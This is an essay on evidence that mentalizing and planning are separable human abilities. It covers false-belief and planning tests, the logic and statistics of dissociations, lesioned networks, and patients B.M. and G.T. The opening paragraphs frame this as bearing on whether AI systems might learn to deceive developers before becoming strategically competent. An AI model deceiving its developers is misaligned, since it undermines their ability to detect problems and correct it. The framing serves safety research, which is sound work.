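# Theory of mind and planning as separable abilities in humans, and what this implies for deception and strategy in AI

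## Mentalizing, planning and how each is tested

Mentalizing, or theory of mind, is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or intends, and to use that to explain or predict what they do. Planning is choosing and ordering several steps towards a goal, before or while acting. It is part of executive function, the set of control processes behind goal-directed behaviour. Most adults can do both, and in ordinary life the two work together so closely that they can look like one general intelligence, but researchers have described people who seem to have one without the other. Patient B.M. had great trouble understanding other people's thoughts but did well on tests of executive function, while patient G.T. planned badly but mentalized normally. These cases raise the question of whether the two abilities are separable in humans and, if so, whether that tells us anything about artificial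 intelligence.

For AI, the order in which deception and strategic competence might develop matters. Deception means acting to give another agent a false belief, for some end. Strategic competence means pursuing a goal over many steps, including steps that depend on how others will respond. If AI systems learned to deceive before they became competent strategists, developers might catch weak systems in clumsy deceptions before any system was dangerous. Developers might never get that warning if strategic competence came first or the two developed together.

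The human evidence comes from a fairly small set of tests, and few of them measure only the ability they are named for. For example, a child may fail a mentalizing test because they lost track of the story.

### Tests of mentalizing

The usual starting point is the false-belief test, in which the examiner tells or acts out a story about someone with a mistaken belief and then asks what that person will do. The belief has to be mistaken because otherwise a child who ignored the person's mind and answered from the facts would still be right. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* retells the original story, devised by the developmental psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A boy puts something in a cupboard and goes out to play, his mother moves it, and the child being tested has to predict where the boy will look when he comes back.

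The Sally-Anne test is the best-known variant, often played with puppets. Sally puts a ball in one of two places and leaves. Anne moves the ball to the other place and leaves too. Sally returns, and the examiner asks where she will look for her ball. As a control, the examiner also asks where the ball is now. In *Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years*, children earned the point only if they answered both questions correctly, which screens out those who had lost track of the object.

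Besides mentalizing, the child must remember where the ball was and who was there when it moved, and must understand the question. Passing also requires inhibition, the ability to hold back a dominant response, which here is pointing to where the ball really is. Eddy (2019), in *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such tests, notes that in eye-movement studies, children look longer at the correct place from about age three but usually give the correct answer aloud only from about four. Weak inhibition could explain the gap, but looking in the right direction may also take less understanding than answering does.

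A first-order test, such as Sally-Anne, concerns a belief about the world, while a second-order test concerns a belief about another person's belief. *Social Cognition Deficits as a Target of Early Intervention for Psychoses* lists the ice-cream van story among the second-order tests that examiners read aloud to patients. John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream from a van. Mary has no money, so she goes home to fetch some, expecting the van to stay where it is. The man then tells John that he is driving to the church. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. Later John calls at the house and hears that Mary has gone to buy an ice cream. The examiner then asks where John thinks she has gone. The correct answer is the park, because John doesn't know that Mary knows the van is at the church.

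Second-order stories give the child a lot to keep track of, and some versions also require the child to explain the answer. *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* used a second-order Sally-Anne story in which Sally secretly watches Anne move the marble. Children who correctly said that Anne expects Sally to look in the basket earned between one and three points, depending on how fully they described the two characters' states of mind, so a child who reasons well but explains badly loses points.

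Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, summarise two studies of how language and executive function contribute to performance on theory-of-mind tests. Li and Leung tested 150 Mandarin-speaking preschoolers and young schoolchildren. Executive function predicted first-order scores when they controlled for age, but not when they also controlled for language. It predicted second-order scores even when they controlled for both. De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 children aged three to five on three occasions over a few months. By the third, the main direct contribution to false-belief reasoning came from the children's grasp of sentences that contain one statement inside another, such as "Sally thinks that the ball is in the basket". Vocabulary and executive function also contributed. Failing a second-order test is therefore weaker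 evidence of trouble with mentalizing than failing Sally-Anne, because a child can fail it for more reasons unrelated to mentalizing.

Passing a false-belief test can also mislead. Many autistic people pass these tests, even second-order ones, and *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives this as the reason researchers built harder ones. The psychologist Francesca Happé wrote the Strange Stories, 24 short stories in which people say things they do not literally mean or act on a misunderstanding, with six control stories about physical events. In one, a mother cooks her daughter Ann's favourite meal. Ann keeps watching television and does not thank her, and the mother says, "That's what I call politeness!" The examiner asks whether what the mother said was true and why she said it. Under the graded scoring that Eddy describes, a full answer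 about thoughts and feelings earns two points and a partial one earns one.

Eddy's review lists studies in which scores on the Strange Stories varied with reading comprehension, IQ and executive function, and cautions that the control stories are not well matched to the others. Someone who does worse on the stories about minds may therefore have found them harder for reasons unrelated to mentalizing. In another study that Dowker and Frye summarise, Montgomery and colleagues gave 207 adults the Strange Stories, a higher-order false-belief test and a test in which people describe the movements of animated triangles. Scores on the three tests correlated rather weakly but shared a common factor, which was more closely related to vocabulary than to executive function. In adults, then, language may confound scores more than executive function does, at least on these tests.

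The faux pas test, which researchers first wrote for older children and then adapted for adults, has ten stories in which someone unwittingly says something hurtful and ten in which nobody does. In one story, Kim has made an apple pie for her uncle, and as she brings it out he says that he loves pies, except apple ones. The examiner asks whether anyone said something awkward, who said it, why it was awkward, why they said it, and whether the uncle knew that the pie was apple. A good answer recognizes both the uncle's ignorance and Kim's disappointment. The listener also has to remember the story, and some researchers add pictures to make this easier. Eddy points out that knowledge of manners can help too. A person who has learned that it is rude to criticize the food may spot the faux pas without thinking about what anybody knew.

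No test has fully avoided these problems. In the Yoni task, people judge what a cartoon face is thinking of or likes from its gaze and expression. The task was designed to minimize demands on language and executive function, but Eddy still found reports that executive function and IQ affected scores. In nearly all the popular tests, the examiner's questions also prompt people to think about minds, so someone who can mentalize when asked but seldom does so spontaneously will score normally.

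### Executive function and planning

Hill (2004), in *Evaluating the theory of executive dysfunction in autism*, calls executive function an umbrella term for planning, working memory (keeping information in mind while using it), inhibition, impulse control, set shifting (switching to a different thought or action when the situation changes), and starting and monitoring one's actions. On her account, all of these require a person to disengage from the immediate surroundings to guide what they do.

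Planning belongs to this family and combines several abilities. Hill describes it as looking ahead, finding alternatives, choosing among them, carrying out the plan and revising it as things change. This takes some working memory and some inhibition, so a person may plan badly because either is weak. But a person can inhibit a habitual response without planning.

Two of the most common tests of executive function involve very little planning. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, number or shape without being told which. The examiner says only whether each card is right or wrong, and after a while changes the rule. People who keep sorting by the old rule have trouble shifting set. In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green, and must name the ink colour. This measures inhibition because they have to suppress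 the stronger habit of reading the word.

### Tests of planning

The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice designed the Tower of London to assess planning in patients with frontal lobe damage. The test has three coloured balls and three pegs. From left to right, the pegs get shorter and hold three balls, two balls and one ball. People must match a target arrangement in the fewest possible moves, moving one ball at a time from the top of one peg to another.

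Suppose the left peg holds a blue ball with a red one on top of it, the middle peg holds a green ball, and the right peg is empty. The target is red on the left, green in the middle and blue on the right. The shortest solution has three moves:

1. Move red from the left peg to the middle peg, on top of green.
2. Move blue from the left peg to the right peg.
3. Move red back from the middle peg to the left peg.

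The first move looks like a mistake because it takes red off the peg where red has to finish. Moving red to the empty peg on the right is more tempting, but that peg holds only one ball, so red would block blue and the person would need four moves instead of three. To see this in advance, the person has to imagine the position two moves ahead, remember it, and resist using the empty peg. The task therefore draws on working memory and inhibition as well as planning. Hill makes the same criticism of tower tasks in general, including the older Tower of Hanoi, which uses disks.

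She adds that such tests have low test–retest reliability among healthy people, meaning that the same person may score quite differently on another day. This is a serious problem when the argument rests on one patient's score. Studies that report Tower of London scores may also have given their patients quite different problems. Brancaccio, de Chiusole and Stefanutti (2022), in *Algorithms for the adaptive assessment of procedural knowledge and skills*, count 36 possible arrangements of the balls and so 1,260 different problems, of which Shallice's original test used 12. A problem's difficulty depends on the number of moves, the number of alternative solutions and how the balls are stacked at the start and finish.

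The Zoo Map test looks more like ordinary life. It comes from the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome, a set of tasks meant to reveal the everyday difficulties of people with executive problems. The examiner gives people a map of a zoo, a list of places to visit and some rules. In the version that *Linking social cognition with social interaction* describes, one rule is not to take a certain trail twice. In the first part, people work out their own route. In the second, they only have to follow an order of visits that the examiner gives them. *Executive function does not predict coping with symptoms in stable patients* used only the score from the first part, because that is the part that requires planning. The second part is still a useful check, because someone who fails the first and passes the second can evidently read the map and follow instructions.

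The Six Elements test gives people less guidance. The usual version has six sub-tasks, two each of dictation, arithmetic and picture naming. People have ten minutes, which is far too little to finish them all. They must do some of each sub-task and may not do two of the same kind in a row. The items are easy, but the test is difficult because people must divide their time and remember to switch sub-tasks without being told when.

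*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three patients with injuries involving the prefrontal region, at the front of the brain. All scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal-lobe function. Yet all three had severe difficulty with two tests in which they had to carry out several simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes. They typically spent too long on one task. The researchers ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation, and argued that the patients could not bring an earlier intention back to mind after a delay when nothing in front of them reminded them of it.

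Card sorting and the Stroop test supply that reminder constantly. A new card or word arrives every few seconds, the person responds, and in card sorting the examiner immediately says whether the response was right, so in effect the examiner does the organising. In *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures*, Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) argue that these older tests came almost by accident from experimental traditions far removed from current thinking about executive function, and that clinicians would do better to start from what people have to do in daily life. The evidence here comes from only three patients, one of whom did not do as well on the other frontal tests. Still, the other two passed the standard tests and could not organise half an hour of activity, which is enough to show that passing does not guarantee intact planning.

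Failure on the Six Elements test also needs careful interpretation. In a study from the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on an adapted version because they broke its rules, although their strategy was sound. They could make a plan but did not keep to it. The same patients also showed deficits on some traditional tests, including word fluency and Trail Making, in which people join numbered and lettered dots in order. Card sorting showed a deficit only when the researchers combined the patients with left- and right-sided damage.

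### Why "executive function" and "planning" are not interchangeable

Researchers often measure executive function in general, and later writers then cite the result as if it concerned planning. *Advantages of the multiple case series approach* lists the Zoo Map and Six Elements tests under executive function, along with card sorting, word fluency, proverb interpretation, and a test in which people estimate things like the length of the average man's spine. We can learn very little from a low score on some of these tests about whether a person can order the steps towards a goal.

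The label "planning" can also be applied too broadly. Hill's evidence on planning includes a study of adults that used part B of the Trail Making test, in which people join 1 to A, A to 2, 2 to B and so on. The rule fixes the order of the dots, so the task requires hardly any planning. The effort goes into alternating between numbers and letters, which is more naturally called set shifting.

The confusion is most misleading when it involves inhibition. Much of the research on young children measures inhibition, working memory and set shifting but not planning, and the Sally-Anne test also requires inhibition. A child who blurts out the first answer that comes to mind may fail both Sally-Anne and a children's version of the Stroop test for that reason. Scores on the two tests would then be correlated across a class of four-year-olds, and a reader could easily mistake this for a link between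 mentalizing and planning, although nobody had tested the children's planning.

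## What a dissociation proves and what it does not

A dissociation occurs when one ability is impaired while another is spared. A patient who plans badly but mentalizes normally shows a single dissociation. If another patient plans normally but mentalizes badly, the two patients form a double dissociation. G.T. and B.M. appear to be such a pair. How much such a pair proves depends partly on logic and partly on the statistics of comparing one person with a small group.

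### Why one patient is not enough

A single dissociation may show only that one test is harder than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but has trouble running. Running puts more strain on the knee than walking does, so it would be wrong to conclude that walking does not involve the knee.

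Shallice turned this into a general argument, which *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out. Suppose that two tasks depend on the same mental resource, such as working memory, and that brain damage reduces it. As the resource shrinks, performance on each task gets worse or stays the same, but it may fall faster on one. Shallice called the resulting pattern a resource artefact. A patient may pass Sally-Anne and fail the Six Elements test simply because brain damage left them enough working memory to follow the short story in the first test but not enough for the second.

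A second patient with the opposite pattern seems to rule this out, because neither test can be harder than the other for everyone. But Shallice showed that one shared resource can still produce pairs that look like opposites. In this invented example, both scores are out of 100 and depend on the same resource:

| Person | Resource lost | Mentalizing score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0% | 100 | 100 |
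| Patient A | 40% | 95 | 60 |
| Patient B | 80% | 5 | 20 |

Damage to a single resource can leave Patient A much better at mentalizing than planning and Patient B better at planning than mentalizing. This happens if the mentalizing score holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while the planning score falls steadily. B, who has more damage, then does worse than A on both tests. Shallice therefore looked for a crossover, in which A scores higher than B on one test and lower on the other. Damage to a single resource cannot produce a crossover, as long as losing some of the resource never improves either score.

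Davies uses the history of memory research to show what a genuine double dissociation can achieve. In the 1960s the dominant view was that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient H.M. fitted this view. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Shallice studied K.F., who after a head injury could repeat only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally. On the dominant view, K.F. should have had great trouble learning anything new, and when Warrington first described the case to Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. H.M. alone could not have cast doubt on that view, because it already allowed for patients like him.

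### Comparing one patient with a control group

Researchers usually compare a patient with a small group of healthy people of similar age and education. The neuropsychologist John Crawford and his colleagues developed the standard method:

t = (x − mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, n is the number of controls, and the mean and standard deviation (s) come from the controls' scores. The formula divides the difference between x and the mean by more than s because the controls' mean is only an estimate of the mean for all healthy people, and another group of controls would have given a slightly different one. The variance of that estimate is s²/n. Adding it to s², the variance among individuals, gives s² × (n + 1)/n, and the square root of this is the denominator. The researchers then look up t in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because s is also an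 estimate.

Bird, Castelli and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'*, used this method for G.T.'s results on the faux pas test. They combined 50 possible points, for noticing each faux pas, explaining it, and recognizing the stories that had none, into a score between 0 and 1. G.T. scored 0.84. Sixteen controls had a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so

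t = (0.84 − 0.94) / (0.1 × √(17/16)) = −0.1 / 0.103 ≈ −0.97

With 15 degrees of freedom, about 17% of healthy people would score this low or lower. The usual cutoff is 5%, so G.T. was not significantly impaired.

This is weaker than saying that her mentalizing was intact. The average control scored 47, and only a score of 37 or lower would have fallen below the cutoff, so an average person could lose nine points after a stroke and still count as normal. Short tests are even less able to detect a deficit. Bird and colleagues also showed G.T. four animations in which triangles seemed to do things like bluff or surprise each other, and asked her to choose the right description of each from four options. She got two right, while eight controls averaged three. By the same formula, only a score of one or zero would have counted as impaired, and someone choosing at random would get at least two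 right about one time in four. The researchers accept that this test had little power to detect a subtle deficit.

The psychologist McIntosh has shown that testing more controls raises statistical power only up to a hard limit, because there is still only one patient. Suppose an injury lowers everyone's score by one standard deviation. Even with unlimited controls, the 5% cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations below the healthy mean, so only people who were already at least 0.64 below the mean, about a quarter, would drop under it. The other three-quarters would pass as unimpaired. *The R package singcar*, which describes software for these comparisons, argues that for some purposes such misses may do more harm than false alarms. Arguing about whether mentalizing and planning are separable is surely one of those purposes, since every dissociation includes a claim that one ability is spared.

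By the conventional definition, a patient has a classical dissociation if one score is impaired and the other is in the normal range. But two scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff and still be nearly the same. A patient at the 4th percentile on planning and the 6th on mentalizing would qualify. Crawford and his colleagues therefore also required the difference between the patient's two scores to be unusually large compared with the differences among controls. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* (2005) found that the conventional criteria very often misclassified patients with equally severe deficits on both tasks as having a dissociation, while the stricter criteria kept such errors to an acceptable level. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the difference between tasks is logically necessary. Dropping the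 requirement for a clear deficit on one task makes real dissociations easier to detect.

*Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* (Bocchi, Palmiero and colleagues, 2020) describes two stroke patients who met the stricter criteria in opposite directions. One test was a version of the Tower of London. In the other, the Minefield Task, people study the positions of "mines" on a large floor chessboard for ten seconds. The experimenters then remove the mines, and people must trace the shortest route that avoids where they were.

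| | Tower of London (maximum 48) | Minefield Task (maximum 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten controls | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| Patient 1 | 24 | 9 |
| Patient 2 | 46 | 2 |

Patient 1's deficit on the Tower of London was only borderline by itself. But Bocchi and colleagues estimated that just 0.2% of healthy people would show a larger gap between that test and the Minefield Task than she did, and 0.9% a larger gap than Patient 2. They conclude that planning a route is a distinct ability from planning moves on a board. The Minefield Task also depends on remembering where the mines were, although Patient 2 had no difficulty on separate tests of spatial memory. If the two planning abilities are distinct, a patient whose mentalizing dissociates from one kind of planning may not show the same dissociation with another.

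### What the inference assumes

Davies lists some assumptions needed to infer the structure of a normal mind from patients' scores. One is that the mind has components that work somewhat independently. Another, subtractivity, is that brain damage can remove or weaken components but does not add new ones or reorganize the rest. A third, universality, is that healthy people all have the same components, even if some people's work better than others'. If a patient had always got through social life by memorizing rules of etiquette, a good score on the faux pas test after a stroke would reveal little about how other people mentalize. A patient may also use the remaining abilities to do a test in a new way, which is consistent with subtractivity but can make a damaged ability look spared.

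Even if all these assumptions hold, the two abilities may share some components, as long as each also needs something the other does not. For example, mentalizing and planning could both depend on working memory and still dissociate in G.T. and B.M.

The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner made the more basic criticism, in 1988 and again in the editorial *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), that a double dissociation does not logically require two processes. If a single setting in the mind, like a volume control, were too low in one patient and too high in another, each could do badly at a different task, while people with a normal setting did well at both. Shallice's crossover rule does not exclude this, because a lower setting is sometimes better. Davies describes a simulation of this kind, in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed one parameter of a trained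 network. At low values, the network did better on new items that followed the general rule than on the exceptions it had learned, and at high values it did better on the exceptions.

In a commentary from the same debate, Kadlec and van Rooij explain that a stronger pattern, the reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. It requires at least three people, with one pair differing in opposite directions on the two tasks, as in a double dissociation, and another pair differing in the same direction. A third patient who did badly at both tasks could complete the pattern, because that patient would not fit anywhere on a scale from "too low" to "too high". But the two processes need not be mentalizing and planning, since the third patient might have the wrong setting and also be very tired.

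### Damaged networks and what they imply

Researchers can damage an artificial neural network, whose structure they know exactly, and see which abilities fail. In *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) did this with a network that read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and another set cleaned it up. Both sets handled every word, and no part of the network was specifically for concrete or abstract words. Yet when Plaut removed 20% of the connections leading in from the spelling, the network became very bad at abstract words and stayed fairly good at concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more. Davies explains that concrete words have more features of meaning, so training had made the clean-up stage especially good at restoring them. Concrete words could therefore survive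 a poor first version, but they suffered more when the clean-up failed.

Malharin and colleagues tried this in a simpler network with only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning made most copies worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some copies were worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among meanings nearly always hurt concrete words more, so only one of the two sites gave a double dissociation. They also used a much looser standard than Crawford's, counting cases where both kinds of word got worse but one declined more than the other.

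*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) argues that double dissociations are only the tails of a bell curve, because random damage to one system, repeated often enough, will produce a few lopsided results in each direction. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow later tested this in a study that Davies discusses. They trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 cases the network kept at least 95% of its performance on regular verbs but lost half or more on irregular ones, and in one case the reverse happened.

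Davies replies that none of this undermines neuropsychology, because its practitioners never really treated a double dissociation as a proof. They look for the best explanation, as other scientists do, and the networks have added some candidates. Bayes' theorem shows how the evidence can still count:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the double dissociation with two systems / its probability with one)

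Davies estimates from Plunkett and Bandelow's figures that two randomly damaged copies of their network would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. The figure for a network with two separate systems is unknown, though researchers could measure it in the same way. If that figure were one in 10,000, finding a double dissociation would multiply the odds of two systems by about 75.

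That calculation overstates the evidence for separate systems if researchers have sought out striking patients. A random pair of Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged networks would almost never form a double dissociation, but their whole collection did contain one. Neuropsychologists also see many patients and mostly write about the unusual ones. Plunkett and Bandelow suggest counting how often each pattern occurs. If there are two separate systems, neither pattern has any particular reason to be much rarer, whereas in their single network one was more than a hundred times rarer than the other. Several patients with each pattern are therefore better evidence than one striking pair.

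The case for separate systems can also be stronger if the patients have damage in different parts of the brain, as Davies argues. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made this part of his definition of double dissociation in 1955, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped this requirement because they were interested in the mind rather than the brain.

The simulations are a weaker objection to separating mentalizing from planning than to separating the tasks they model. Reading concrete words and reading abstract words are nearly the same activity, so one network could plausibly do both, but following a story about a mistaken belief has much less in common with moving balls between pegs. A more plausible rival explanation for mentalizing and planning is that both tests depend, to different degrees, on something like working memory or language.

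### Developmental disorders are not lesions

The assumptions about adult patients are harder to defend for people whose condition began before or soon after birth. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), the psychologist Karmiloff-Smith objected to treating such a condition as a set of intact and impaired modules. An adult stroke patient had a mature, specialised brain before the injury. In *The clue is in the genes . . . or is it?* (2002), she pointed out that this specialisation may be the result of development, so an infant's brain need not have the same organisation. An early problem in one area could then affect how many others develop.

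Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, use the name Residual Normality for the disputed assumption that development can go wrong in one respect while everything else develops normally. They consider it unsupported and think it biases which data researchers collect. A researcher who takes it for granted has little reason to ask how a child reached a normal score. One child may pass the Sally-Anne test by understanding what Sally believes, but another, whose mentalizing is not intact in the ordinary sense, may pass by laboriously working through the wording of the story.

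The dispute is unresolved. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) replies that there is no evidence of a fundamentally different mental architecture in any developmental disorder, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. It also argues that modular theories can accommodate development. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, agree with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith about children and extend the doubt to adults, because different abnormalities can produce contrasting deficits in one integrated system. For autism and similar conditions, a single normal score is poor evidence that an ability is spared. Normal scores on several quite different tests are better evidence, because a child is less likely to have a workaround for all of them.

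### Separable, independent and unordered

Double dissociations in adults are evidence only that two abilities are separable, meaning that either can be absent or damaged while the other works. People often confuse this with two different claims. The first is that the abilities are statistically independent, meaning that knowing how good someone is at one doesn't help predict how good they are at the other. The second is that the abilities have no fixed order, meaning that neither always appears first.

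Suppose 100 adults take a mentalizing test and a planning test. Forty do well on both, forty do badly on both, ten do well only on mentalizing and ten do well only on planning. If the tests are accurate, the abilities are separable, since some people have each without the other. But the abilities are far from independent, because 80% of the good mentalizers plan well, compared with 50% of all the adults.

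The correlation between two tests also affects how surprising a dissociation is. *Quantifying dissociations in neuropsychological research* (2003) argues that researchers should account for this correlation when they assess whether a double dissociation could have arisen by chance. If scores are normally distributed and the tests are uncorrelated, about one healthy person in six has scores at least two standard deviations apart. If the correlation is 0.8, only about one in 600 does.

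Questions of order need evidence from children. Here is an invented table of 100 children aged three to five:

| | Passes planning test | Fails planning test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes mentalizing test | 40 | 0 |
| Fails mentalizing test | 25 | 35 |

Some children plan without mentalizing, but none mentalizes without planning. This is a one-way dissociation, and researchers have reported one in autistic children. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect 14 children (40% of 35) to mentalize without planning. Finding none suggests that children learn to plan before they learn to mentalize. Finding none in a sample of only ten children would suggest very little, because we would expect only 1.4 and would find none by chance about one time in five.

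Even in the larger group, there are other explanations. The mentalizing test may be harder, as in Shallice's argument, and an easier one might fill the cell. A few children in that cell would not disprove a fixed order, because Sally-Anne has only two hiding places and a child who guesses will be right half the time. Following the same children for a year or two to see which test each passes first would be more convincing. Even then, a reliable order would not show that one ability depends on the other. Most children walk before they speak in sentences, for example, but children who cannot walk still learn to speak.

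Dissociations in adult patients also don't rule out an order of development. Davies points out that two components may operate independently in an adult although one needed the other during learning, just as a finished stone arch stands without the wooden frame used to build it. Reading provides a possible example. Many children learn to read by sounding words out. Patient G.R., who had a severe brain injury from a missile, could no longer turn print into sound in this way, but he still got some of the meaning. He read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". His case shows that an adult can get from print to meaning without sounding the word out, but it leaves open whether he could have learned to read that way as a boy.

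Bird and colleagues likewise raise the possibility that the frontal areas G.T. lost are necessary for acquiring the ability to mentalize, even though she could still mentalize without them at 62. They suggest looking for people who suffered similar damage very early in life.

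## Patients who lost one ability and kept the other

### B.M.: poor mentalizing with normal planning

*Dissociation between 'theory of mind' and executive functions in a patient* (Fine, Lumsden and Blair, 2001) describes B.M., a 32-year-old man with damage to the left amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. On a brain scan the damage looked like a slow-growing tumour, probably present since birth or early childhood. His frontal lobes looked normal. As a child he was clumsy, walked and talked late, kept away from his siblings and showed little imaginative play. He worked as a caterer until his arrest in 1994 and was later convicted of murder and rape. A psychiatrist who saw him in prison diagnosed schizophrenia, and others later diagnosed Asperger's syndrome, a label then used for milder forms of autism.

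B.M. had an IQ of 103 and no significant problems with memory or language. Of the IQ subtests he took, he did best on the one about everyday customs and practical situations, so he seems to have known social conventions.

The patient took five false-belief tests. He passed the two first-order ones, including Sally-Anne, and failed all three second-order ones, including the ice-cream van story. He answered every control question correctly, so he had followed the stories and remembered them. Children normally pass all five somewhere between the ages of four and eight.

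For the other mentalizing tests, the researchers compared him with 13 healthy men of similar education, though not every man took every test.

| Test (maximum score) | B.M. | Controls' mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons about mental states (10) | 1 | 5.8 (4–8) |
| Cartoons about physical events (10) | 9 | 8.3 (6–10) |
| Strange Stories about minds (24) | 17 | 22.6 (19–24) |
| Strange Stories about physical events (8) | 6 | 6.5 (5–8) |
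| Understanding sarcasm (24) | 5 | 22.3 (18–24) |
| Understanding metaphor (24) | 23 | 23.8 (23–24) |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the same stories contained both metaphor and sarcasm. In one, Karen is very thin but tells her friend Jen that she is going on a diet. Jen says this is good because Karen is so enormous, and then calls her a stick. Nobody can literally be a stick, and the word itself suggests thinness, so a listener can understand the metaphor without considering what Jen thinks. But "enormous" could be meant literally, so to reject that meaning the listener has to realise that Jen does not believe it. Whenever B.M. misunderstood a sarcastic remark, he took it literally.

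Some of his other results are weaker evidence of impairment than they appear. On a second set of cartoons about mental states, he scored 6 out of 21, which Fine and colleagues count as below normal because the lowest control scored 7. The controls averaged 10.7, with a standard deviation of 3.1. By Crawford's method, about one healthy man in twelve would do as badly, even if all 13 controls took this test. His sarcasm score was clearly abnormal, at about eight standard deviations below the mean.

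B.M. then took 16 tests of executive function and was normal or better on all of them. Five involved setting a goal and working towards it, which is close to planning. He scored 25 on the Tower of London, where the controls averaged 26.6 with a standard deviation of 4.0. He got 3 out of 4 on the Zoo Map and full marks on the Six Elements test. He also got full marks on Key Search, in which people draw the path they would walk to find keys lost in a field, and on a practical puzzle that takes several steps to solve. He scored higher than any control on the Hayling test of inhibition, in which people hear a sentence with its last word missing and must supply a word that does *not* fit.

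These scores count against the view of the psychologist Douglas Frye and his colleagues that mentalizing is just one use of a general ability to follow rules nested inside other rules. The five planning-like tests require such rules, and B.M. had no trouble with them. Josef Perner had argued instead that executive function depends on theory of mind, because people need a theory of mind to control their own actions. If so, someone with a poor one should have executive problems. Fine and colleagues take B.M. as evidence against this too, but the case is less decisive here because B.M. passed both first-order tests, so he did understand that people can have mistaken beliefs. Perner could reply that this much theory of mind is enough for executive function. B.M.'s case shows that normal planning is compatible with poor mentalizing, but not whether it is possible with no mentalizing at all.

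### G.T.: poor planning with normal mentalizing

G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher, collapsed at home after a stroke affecting the arteries that supply the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. Bird and colleagues knew of only 13 earlier cases of this kind of stroke. The damage also reached some deeper structures important for memory. In hospital she often thought she was in a school, and she repeatedly left the ward because she was bored. After she went home, her husband noticed lasting problems only with memory and planning. She occasionally cooked for the whole family, although the children had all moved out.

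About three months after the stroke, her IQ was 102. Her reading suggested that it had been around 121 before. She scored normally on the older tests of executive function: card sorting, the Stroop test and part B of the Trail Making test. But on the Six Elements test, she spent more than eight of the ten minutes naming pictures, attempted only two of the six sub-tasks and scored 1 out of 4. Her occupational therapist had seen the same failure to switch tasks outside the testing room. She also scored 1 out of 4 on the Zoo Map, and the examiner abandoned the second part of the Hayling test after four sentences because she could hardly think of a suitable word. G.T. could shift between rules when the examiner's feedback prompted her, but she could not organise ten minutes of easy work, so her loss of executive function was not general.

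Her mentalizing was much better. She put all six picture stories in the right order, including three that make sense only if one understands what the characters are thinking. She also got full marks on a version of the Strange Stories, both for the stories about minds and for those about physical events. In one story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks where his side has hidden its tanks. The soldier knows that his captors expect him to lie, so he tells them the truth. G.T. understood this double bluff, which requires reasoning about what one person thinks another expects. She explained that the soldier expected his captors to take the truth for a lie and search elsewhere.

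G.T. did show one clear deficit, in recognizing when people would be embarrassed. Bird and colleagues gave her 14 short accounts of people who broke a social norm by accident and asked whether each person would be embarrassed. She said yes in 10 cases, while 12 controls averaged 13.3. In one account, Sandra is in a hurry and takes a full trolley to a supermarket checkout for ten items or fewer. G.T. argued that Sandra had made an honest mistake and so had no reason to feel embarrassed. She understood what Sandra knew and intended but misjudged how Sandra would feel.

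The same distinction helps to explain her faux pas score, which was near the bottom of the normal range. When she missed one faux pas, she said everybody was entitled to their own opinion, which suggests that she noticed the remark but did not think it mattered. She also made more mistakes than usual on the control questions, so her poor memory may have lowered her score too.

### How well the two cases fit together

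B.M. and G.T. took only two of the same planning tests. For mentalizing, the nearest match is their versions of the Strange Stories.

| Test | B.M. | G.T. |
|---|---|---|
| Zoo Map | 3 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Six Elements | 4 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Stories about minds | 17 out of 24 | 16 out of 16 |
| Stories about physical events | 6 out of 8 | 16 out of 16 |

B.M. did better at planning and G.T. did better at mentalizing. Shallice looked for this kind of crossover as evidence against a single shared resource, but the results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear.

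The two Zoo Map scores are weak evidence. In the norms that Fine and colleagues used, healthy people averaged only 2.4 on this test, with a standard deviation of 2.0. That standard deviation looks too large for a scale from 0 to 4, but even if it were half as large, G.T.'s score of 1 would not fall below the 5% cutoff. The evidence for her planning deficit therefore comes mainly from the Six Elements test, where B.M.'s controls all scored 3 or 4, and from what her husband and therapists saw.

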